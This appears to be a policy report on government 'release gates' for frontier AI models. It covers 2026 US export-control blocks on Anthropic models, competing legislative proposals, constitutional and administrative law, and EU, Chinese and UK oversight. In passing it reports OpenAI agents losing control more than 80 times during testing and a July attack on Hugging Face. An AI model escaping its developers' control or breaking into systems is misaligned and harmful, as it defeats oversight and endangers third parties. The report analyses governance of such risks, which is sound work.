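"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to these two companies in June and July. It is less certain that the term fits the framework itself, because the framework's critics haven't seen the text. The best test would be a developer that declined the 30-day review and released a covered model anyway. If that developer faced no consequences, the framework would deserve to be called voluntary.

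### Flexibility and secrecy

There is a reasonable case for the administration's approach. In the June order, Trump argued against "overly burdensome regulation" while acknowledging that new capabilities raise new security concerns. Without a fixed procedure, officials could act within days of learning about the Amazon report, reopen Mythos 5 to selected defenders two weeks later, and lift the controls altogether once the safeguards satisfied them. A detailed licensing rule written in 2025 might have measured the wrong capability. Mayer Brown also points out that directives and negotiations don't prevent the government from writing more tailored controls later, once it knows which technical features of a model concern it.

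The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified. Some secrecy is justified, because if the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign attackers would learn which abilities the government fears most. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, since an attacker gains very little from knowing which office reviews a model, how long that office has to decide, or how a developer can contest the decision.

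Those details matter most to companies that were not consulted. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

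The framework gives the largest companies an advantage, because they helped to edit rules that their competitors can't read and can plan their next models and launch dates around those rules. But they also bear the delays. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework and can release what they like, at least until one of them builds something "state-of-the-art" and has to follow rules it has never seen. Customers have a clearer complaint, because about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks before their competitors, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

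Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. A recent court ruling makes the worry about retaliation harder to dismiss. In August, a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The case concerned the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, not the export controls, and the government was expected to fight the ruling.

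Most of these critics don't want the government to lose the power to stop a release. The main dispute is over the rules and appeals that apply to it. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

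### Who did the blocking?

Anthropic itself switched the models off on 12 June. It did so for all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

The list attached to the second letter was closer to a release gate. It named a model and the organisations that could use it, and Lutnick could change it at any time. It resembled an authorisation token in those respects, but no server could check it, so Anthropic's staff had to read the list and restore access for the organisations on it. OpenAI likewise opened GPT-5.6 only to the customers whose names officials had accepted.

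With a signed list and an enforcement point on the company's servers, Lutnick could have ended an organisation's access within minutes by removing it from the list. He would also have needed to control every other route to the model, including the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic could restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day, but had to re-enable it separately on those platforms.

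A gate would have helped most with verification. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 had disappeared from Anthropic's website. But the order also barred the company's foreign employees from using the models in its offices, and the department largely had to rely on Anthropic to enforce that ban and report honestly whether it had worked.

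## What law would a binding release gate need?

When the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026, it stretched an export law, gave no reasons and set no end date. A gate that carried out such orders automatically would need a firmer legal basis, because it would carry out doubtful orders too. Congress has not passed a law specifically to let an official refuse a release on safety grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for a federal law that June, but they disagree about whether anyone should have that power.

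### Two companies' proposals

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response. Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

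In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission isn't really a gate. Her sharper objection is that the deadline makes the duty least binding when CAISI is busiest. If the centre could finish four evaluations a quarter and developers submitted six models, two would go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan would either fund CAISI to match its workload or replace automatic permission at the deadline with a limited extension. She grants that OpenAI's design prevents a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers.

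Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. It wants the law to provide some way "to block or deter" dangerous deployments, and describes one in which an agency looks for four kinds of violation:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The outside evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
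- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Most capable" models; no threshold given | Over 10²⁵ training operations, from a developer with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year |
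| Tests | Federal evaluation before public release; yearly private audit | Developer's own tests on four catastrophic risks; review by an outside evaluator |
| Deadlines | Congress sets one for CAISI; the developer may deploy if it passes | Outside evaluation starts within six months of enactment; risk reports every six months; incident reports within 15 days |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines that rise with repeat violations and with global revenue; bans on deployment |
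| Appeal | None described, as there is no refusal | Agency must sue, or the developer gets expedited court review |

Anthropic's plan is looser than the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime, to which Khan compares it. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. Anthropic would have a developer publish its safety document when it deploys a model, and have the evaluator review the latest six-monthly risk report, so a new model could be on sale for months before an outsider had assessed it. Anthropic also presents the blocking power as a set of options, and accepts that lawmakers might begin with something lighter.

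The difference from a full release gate is clearest as three rules:

*OpenAI:* deploy if the evaluation is finished *or* the deadline has passed

*Anthropic:* deploy unless an order forbids it

*full gate:* deploy only if a valid permission exists

A server that applied Anthropic's rule would check a list of forbidden models. If it lost contact with the list, it would have to carry on, because stopping would turn every network fault into a ban that no official had ordered. So neither company has proposed a gate that blocks by default, and engineers couldn't add one to either scheme without changing its legal effect. Congress would have to decide whether developers may release a model when the authority hasn't ruled on it.

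### Would strict rules protect Anthropic?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face new accusations of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so strict rules would require it to change less than a competitor that does neither.

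Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* answers this by limiting the rules to models and developers above the sizes in the table. That exempts universities and ten-person startups, which don't threaten Anthropic's business, but not a firm that has just reached $500 million in revenue, which might. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of that firm's revenue but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint would work as a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier.

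Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, mainly to keep them independent. If companies contributed in proportion to revenue, the fund would also address much of the complaint about cost. The burden of delay is harder to share. A large company can sell its existing models while it waits for a decision, but a challenger may have only one model. Still, Anthropic was asking for a power that could hurt it too, and two days later the government blocked its newest models without any of the safeguards Anthropic had proposed.

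### What legislatures have done

The states have gone furthest, but only towards requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the deployment of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the part of the bill closest to a release gate, but the governor negotiated its removal.

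Illinois's SB 315 is a similar measure. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in July that Illinois had "advanced" such legislation, which does not necessarily mean the state had enacted it. In June, Khan had described the group of state laws as "recent and pending". OpenAI presents all three measures as a common model for Congress, and the shared requirements it describes do not include an official who can refuse a release.

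The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft released in June by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, is the fullest federal text. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. Developers with over $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed private auditor, who would report every six months. After an audit, the developer would have to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any". A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to comply. Such an order might hold up a model whose developer hadn't published the required report, but the draft's frontier rules give nobody the power to refuse a model because it is dangerous.

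One clause in the draft would hinder a release gate. When companies give the testing centre information for its work, no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. That may encourage companies to be candid, but an authority that received a worrying test result this way might be unable to use it as grounds for refusing the release.

The draft could also leave a gap in regulation. It would suspend state laws on model development for three years, apparently from the day it became law, but give developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The whole scheme would expire after three years, so those duties would apply for about two. Khan warns of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, where Congress could override working state laws before the federal replacement was ready. She points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which after four years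 still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia traces the bill to the June draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It too relies on audits and incident reports. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

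A draft Senate bill came closer to a veto by combining a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. It would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the negotiations had stalled by 29 September. That day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. One objection is enough to defeat such a request, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

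Also on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on frontier safety. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a voluntary measure that commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

A release gate run privately by AI companies would be open to antitrust challenge, a weakness that a statute could fix. Earlier in September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. If the same companies ran a release gate together and refused a competitor's model, that competitor would have a stronger complaint than the subscribers. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress for legal certainty so that developers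 can cooperate on safety. A gate would need a law that goes further, either giving a public body the power to refuse a release, or exempting the companies' joint decisions from antitrust law and requiring that they be supervised.

### Suing afterwards

California took another route on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He relies on a general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights the whole community shares. Neither mentions AI, so the state didn't need a new statute to sue.

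Bonta can also act against conduct that a release gate would miss, because a court can order OpenAI to stop endangering the public even in its own tests. Lawsuits can also bring out facts. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The complaint also states that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's technical report states that the company noticed suspicious activity and then told Hugging Face. A court could compel the evidence to settle which account is correct.

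The size of the penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a misleading statement reached. At a million people, the total would be $5 billion.

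The drawback of liability is that it applies only after the harm has happened. Khan calls this the weakest point of OpenAI's blueprint for the gravest risks, because a court judgment can't undo a biological attack. Liability works better for serious but recoverable harms, like the break-in at Hugging Face, and it gives developers a reason to be careful about risks no regulator has thought of.

A lawsuit can also create a kind of gate. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, deceptive practices and other wrongs, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By September the state was asking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Lau and colleagues report. If a judge agreed, somebody would have to decide whether each new model's guardrails were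 good enough, and a Florida circuit court has no staff to test them.

### What the statute would have to settle

Suppose Congress wanted a full gate, and OpenAI applied for permission to offer a new version of GPT-6 Cyber to the firm that tests hospital networks. The server would have to be set up to accept the right person's signature, and in June it was unclear whose signature counted. A statute would have to name one office, or several with a voting rule, and specify who acts when the post is vacant. Anthropic suggests, as one option, requiring the agency to ask a court for every remedy. That makes political pressure harder to apply but slows the whole process. It seems better to let an official refuse permission for a short time and require a judge's approval for a longer refusal.

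The law must also define what needs permission. Obernolte and Trahan define deployment as making a model available to a third party for any purpose other than developing or assessing it. The exception is sensible because outside testers need the model to assess it. But OpenAI could have described the 20 companies that received GPT-5.6 early as assessors. A gate would need a list of approved testers, or a limit on what they may do with the model.

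The standard for refusing is harder. Obernolte and Trahan define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. They call mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Two honest experts could weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of a pandemic and reach opposite answers. Anthropic's "significant risk" leaves similar room for disagreement, and Khan notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk". Software can't apply any of these standards, but it can check that the named official has signed a finding on each listed risk, and the statute should require it to do only that.

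If the official refuses to sign, OpenAI needs to know why. The server's error code would show only that the signature is missing. The agency should have to identify the finding that failed, the evidence for it and what would change the decision. It could keep the details of a dangerous exploit in a classified annex, provided a judge can read it.

Review has to be fast because a model loses much of its commercial value within months. Courts can act quickly when they must. In 1971, the Supreme Court took 15 days from the first restraining order to decide whether newspapers could keep publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In January 2025, it took a week after hearing arguments to rule on the law that forced the sale of TikTok. Those cases were exceptional, so the statute would need to set a deadline for the court as well as for the agency.

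In an emergency, the law should allow a model to be stopped or permitted quickly. An official who learns on a Saturday that GPT-6 Cyber is helping criminals attack hospitals should be able to stop it at once. Anthropic would permit provisional measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. Senator John Kennedy announced a bill for an AI "kill switch" in September, though Congress had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Defenders may also need emergency permission to use a blocked model, for instance when the authority's computers are down during an attack and the model could find the fault. That permission should require at least two people, expire within days and leave a record, or companies would use it for ordinary launches.

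Finally, a recall order has to bind everyone who can keep the model running. If the law addresses only OpenAI, a cloud company that hosts GPT-6 Cyber could argue that the order doesn't apply to it. Nobody can recall published weights, so for those the statute could only punish people who keep distributing copies.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment makes American courts deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. A release gate is a prior restraint if what it blocks is protected speech.

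*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows what would follow. Ronald Freedman showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, and the state convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may require films to be submitted in advance only if it follows strict procedures. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected speech. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

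A gate that stayed shut until an agency signed would fail this test. It would have to open if the deadline passed without a decision or a lawsuit. The Constitution may therefore require something close to the automatic permission in OpenAI's blueprint, the feature Khan likes least. Her limited extension could still meet the test if the agency had to ask a judge for it. For example, the agency might have 30 days to evaluate GPT-6 Cyber, and could keep the gate shut for another 14 only if it filed its evidence in court before the 30 days ended.

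Whether *Freedman* applies is uncertain, and the closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expressive. It found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and the process lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, the government relaxed the rules, and the larger panel never ruled. The opinion therefore has no force as precedent, though it is well argued.

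Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. It added that code also performs functions, and that the government needs a less demanding justification to regulate those functions. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

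Model weights fit these cases badly. A programmer can read source code to learn an idea, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so weights are more like the machine-readable form of a program. But researchers do publish weights to share their work, and a judge might regard a ban on publication much as the *Bernstein* panel did. A company that offers hosted access sells a service, but the service mostly produces text. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, said she was not prepared, at that early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Other courts may disagree. An agent's payment or break-in has the weakest claim to protection, since a crime isn't protected just because it is committed by typing.

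The government's best precedent is probably the TikTok ruling. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the TikTok law under a moderately strict test because Congress had a national security reason unrelated to what people said on the platform. A gate based on whether a model can write working attack code would have a fair chance under that test, but one based on whether its answers are politically biased would probably fail. The constitutional risk is therefore lowest for a gate on actions and highest for one that screens each answer before a user sees it.

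### Agencies and private certifiers

Even if no speech were involved, an agency running the gate would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Act's definition of a licence covers any agency permit or approval, so an authorisation token from an agency would almost certainly count. The agency would have to decide within a reasonable time and briefly explain a refusal. Before revoking a permission, it would normally have to give written notice and a chance to comply, although it could skip this for wilful violations or when public safety required it. A court could set aside a decision that was arbitrary or exceeded the agency's statutory authority.

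Anthropic had little of this protection in June, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on judicial review. If Congress only added hosted models to export law, developers would still lack that protection. A statute creating a release gate should state that the Administrative Procedure Act applies.

The act would also slow changes to the tests. Khan points out that an agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and justify the result before it can change binding requirements. That can take a year or more, and a cyber test can go out of date in months. Congress could let the agency update the test questions quickly while keeping the pass mark and the list of risks in formal rules. A developer would still argue, with some reason, that a much harder set of questions changes the pass mark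 in practice.

Under Supreme Court precedent, a private certifier may advise and calculate as long as a public body decides. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it accepted a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the federal regulator made the final decisions.

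Obernolte and Trahan stay within this limit, since their auditors report to the testing centre and can't stop anything. Anthropic's plan comes closer to crossing it. To prevent overreach, one of its options bars the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to rely on the developer's or outside evaluator's assessment, so a private evaluator could in effect decide whether a model was too dangerous. A safer gate would require two signatures, first the certifier's on the test report and later an official's on the decision.

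It isn't clear how much thought the official must give each certificate. If the agency's computer countersigned every certificate within a second, a challenger could argue that the certifier, not the agency, was making the decision. Appeals courts disagreed over a similar question about a private body that polices horse racing under Federal Trade Commission supervision, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider. The agency would be in a stronger position if it sometimes rejected certificates and could show why.

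### Limits on the people who hold the keys

A gate would make political misuse easier in one respect, because an official could block a disfavoured company without needing its cooperation. But the same software can hold the official to the rules. Let *B* be an order to block a model that is already on sale, *S* its signature and *K* the authority's public key. The server could apply this rule:

*keep the model blocked if and only if* Verify(*K*, *B*, *S*) = true, *and* today ≤ expiry(*B*), *and* digest(*published reasons*) = digest(*B*), *and* (the block began no more than 14 days ago *or* a court has signed an extension)

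Under this rule, an order without published reasons would have no effect. Officials couldn't quietly replace the reasons later because the digest would no longer match. The 14 days must run from the first order about the same model and evidence, or the authority could restart the period by issuing a new order every fortnight.

Under such a law, Lutnick would have had to publish at least a summary of Amazon's report by the end of 12 June. Anthropic could have answered in court with its finding that a much smaller model could write the same exploit. The June order's restrictions on Fable 5 would have ended on 26 June unless a judge had extended them, and the government would have had to present its evidence to get the extension. In fact the restrictions lasted until 30 June, and no court examined them.

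Software can check that an official has given reasons, but not that they are the real ones. An official who wanted to punish a company could cite a genuine weakness that every model shares. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Published reasons would let a competitor, a journalist or a judge compare the cases. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so some abuses would still go uncorrected.

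Favours are harder to detect than punishments, because a company that gets a quick approval has no reason to sue. Expiring orders don't solve this, so the authority would also have to publish when it received each application, when it made its decision and which customers it approved for early access. If one developer's models regularly waited nine days and another's waited forty with similar test results, the developer that waited longer could use those records as evidence in court.

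## How would a release gate work across borders and for open-weight models?

An American law could settle who may refuse a release in the United States, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell worldwide, and some of their competitors are Chinese. The EU can take a model off its market. China requires a security assessment and a filing before many AI services open to the public. The UK's testers have to rely on the developer's cooperation.

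### What the EU can do

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% would be €1.5 billion.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Under Article 92, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access for these evaluations. Under its procedural rules from July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include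 the weights, the servers that host the model, and anything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also tell the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, which would help keep the test questions secret.

Article 93 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* treats this as the most extreme step. A developer can instead offer safety measures, which the Commission can make binding.

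In the EU, developers can deploy a model unless an order forbids it, which is also the rule Anthropic proposed for the United States. They must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks, but they don't need permission to launch it.

The July rules contain something closer to an emergency stop. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. The clause sets no time limit on the order. A developer could argue that the Commission had no power to create this clause, because it adopted the July rules under parts of the Act that concern evaluations and the procedure for fines, while Article 93 refers only to requesting a restriction, not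 ordering one.

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and so far it has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after finding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Constantin (2026) attributes this to Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

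More questions followed in November about how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter urging the EU to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. By early December the Commission had not announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model.

Some of this caution is deliberate. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice". The AI Office is also small for the job. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

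The Act also may not cover the summer's incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin think the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may struggle to obtain some of the best evidence for refusing a release, such as a test in which the model escaped.

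Even with full access, the AI Office would have to decide what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still largely decide this themselves, along with when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these are choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The teams would see more, but they would still need their own standard before they could refuse a model that met the developer's standard.

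### China and the UK

China comes closer to requiring permission in advance. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". Carvao (2026) writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Stanger (2026) writes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that the regulator checks models before their public launch and settles the actual conditions in private talks with a few leading companies.

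This is an administrative gate. A Chinese company that skipped the filing would risk punishment, but there is no public evidence that its servers or chips would block the model from running. Technical enforcement happens at the network level. The Interim Measures require the regulator to have technical measures taken against foreign AI services that break Chinese rules, and China already blocks many foreign websites. Blocking a website cuts off the whole service and can't filter out individual dangerous answers. Chinese approval is also a poor guide for other countries because the system is closely tied to censorship, and a model could avoid every forbidden political topic while still writing excellent attack code.

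The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Anthropic worked with it before launching Fable 5, according to IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*. If the institute found a serious danger, it could warn the developer and the government, but it couldn't forbid the release. Parliament would probably have to pass a new law to make a British signature a condition of release.

### Does a local gate give a state a veto?

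*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* claims that a state with its own keys could veto models running abroad. Suppose Germany required every hospital to refuse software updates that lacked a German signature. An AI agent running in Virginia could write an update, but the hospital's server wouldn't install it unless the German authority had signed it. The claim holds here because the server is in Germany and the hospital has to obey German law. Germany could impose the same rule on its banks and phone companies.

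But a criminal in another country could use the same model to find a flaw in the hospital's software and break in without requesting an installation. Das lists several ways to bypass a gate, including exported files and secondary gateways, and Germany can't block those outside its territory.

Controlling the answers that ordinary users in Germany receive would also be difficult. Web traffic is encrypted, so equipment at the edge of the German network could detect connections to OpenAI but couldn't read the answers. Germany could block the entire service, though some people would avoid the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. To approve or refuse individual answers, Germany would need OpenAI to send them through the gate.

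A government can make a release gate a condition of doing business, but the developer may prefer to leave the market. For example, a developer with €50 billion in annual revenue might earn 20% of it in the EU and 0.5% in one small country. A gate that cost €300 million a year to run would take 3% of the developer's EU revenue, but more than the €250 million it earns in the small country. The EU could probably insist on the gate, whereas the small country would probably lose the service.

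The EU has already learned that it can do little when a developer or the developer's home government withholds a model. In May it had no access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given mainly to American companies and government agencies, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. At the beginning of June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body to receive it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Then the US export-control order cut ENISA off. Euronews reported the EU's eventual access on 10 September in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

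No European gate caused these delays, and a European key wouldn't have shortened them. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes mixed reactions among allied governments to Washington's demonstration that it could cut off access instantly. If every country had a gate, the rule for a customer in country *c* would be:

*serve the customer only if* permitted(developer's home state) = true *and* permitted(*c*) = true

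Either state can stop the sale, but *c* can't override the home state's refusal. The home state can also stop sales to every other country, while *c* can stop only sales to itself. A local gate therefore lets a state block what enters through channels it controls, but doesn't guarantee that it will have anything to approve.

A state could gain more independence if the developer stored an encrypted copy of the weights in a local data centre, with a local key service. If the US government told the developer to stop, the local copy could technically keep running as long as the local service renewed its key. But the developer would first have to send the weights abroad, and US export law gives the government a much clearer power to prevent that than to block hosted access.

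### When Washington approves and Brussels refuses

Suppose a future American authority signs a permission for a new version of GPT-6 Cyber. The AI Office evaluates the same model and decides its safeguards are too weak, and the Commission restricts it in the EU. OpenAI serves both markets, and one of its customers, the firm that tests hospital networks, has offices in Boston and Munich.

OpenAI can obey both governments, because the American permission allows it to sell the model without obliging it to sell in Europe. It could withdraw the model everywhere, or program its servers to treat the two markets differently:

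*open the session if and only if* the US permission is valid, *and* (EU rules don't cover the session *or* no EU restriction is in force)

The difficulty is deciding which sessions EU rules cover:

| Session | Result |
|---|---|
| Boston employee tests a Boston hospital | Opens |
| Munich employee tests a Munich hospital | Blocked |
| Munich employee connects through the Boston office | Opens, unless OpenAI checks where the employee works |
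| Boston employee tests a Munich hospital | Depends on the wording of the EU restriction |

Location checks on chips don't help with the Munich employee who connects through Boston, because they locate the server, not the user. OpenAI could give each office its own accounts and verify who works there, but it would still have to trust the firm not to share them. The last case, work done in Boston for a hospital in Munich, raises a legal question that can't be settled by the server alone. The AI Act applies to some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so the Commission would have to state whether its restriction covers that work.

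The refusal might also protect Munich less than the Commission hoped. If GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards are weak, criminals outside the EU can still use it against Munich's hospitals, while the hospitals' own testers can't use it. A refusal by an importing state works better against harm that happens where people use the model, such as a faulty agent that changes patients' records. Against cyberattacks, it is mainly useful as leverage, since OpenAI might improve the safeguards everywhere to get back into the European market.

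OpenAI would face a direct conflict if one government demanded what the other forbade. The Commission could request access to the weights for an evaluation and fine OpenAI for refusing. Under an American order like the one in June, OpenAI could face criminal penalties for giving any foreign person access. No company has faced both at once, because the June order ended a month before the Commission's powers took effect.

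A gate would make this conflict worse. The server would automatically block the evaluators because they lacked an American permission, and OpenAI would then be breaking European law. Das leaves governments to decide which country's law should prevail. The simplest solution would be a standing American exemption for official evaluators from friendly governments, agreed in advance.

### Weights that anyone can download

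A developer can treat Boston and Munich differently only while it keeps a model's weights on its own servers. Once it publishes them, people in both cities can get the model, whatever either government decided. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights separately, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISSI.

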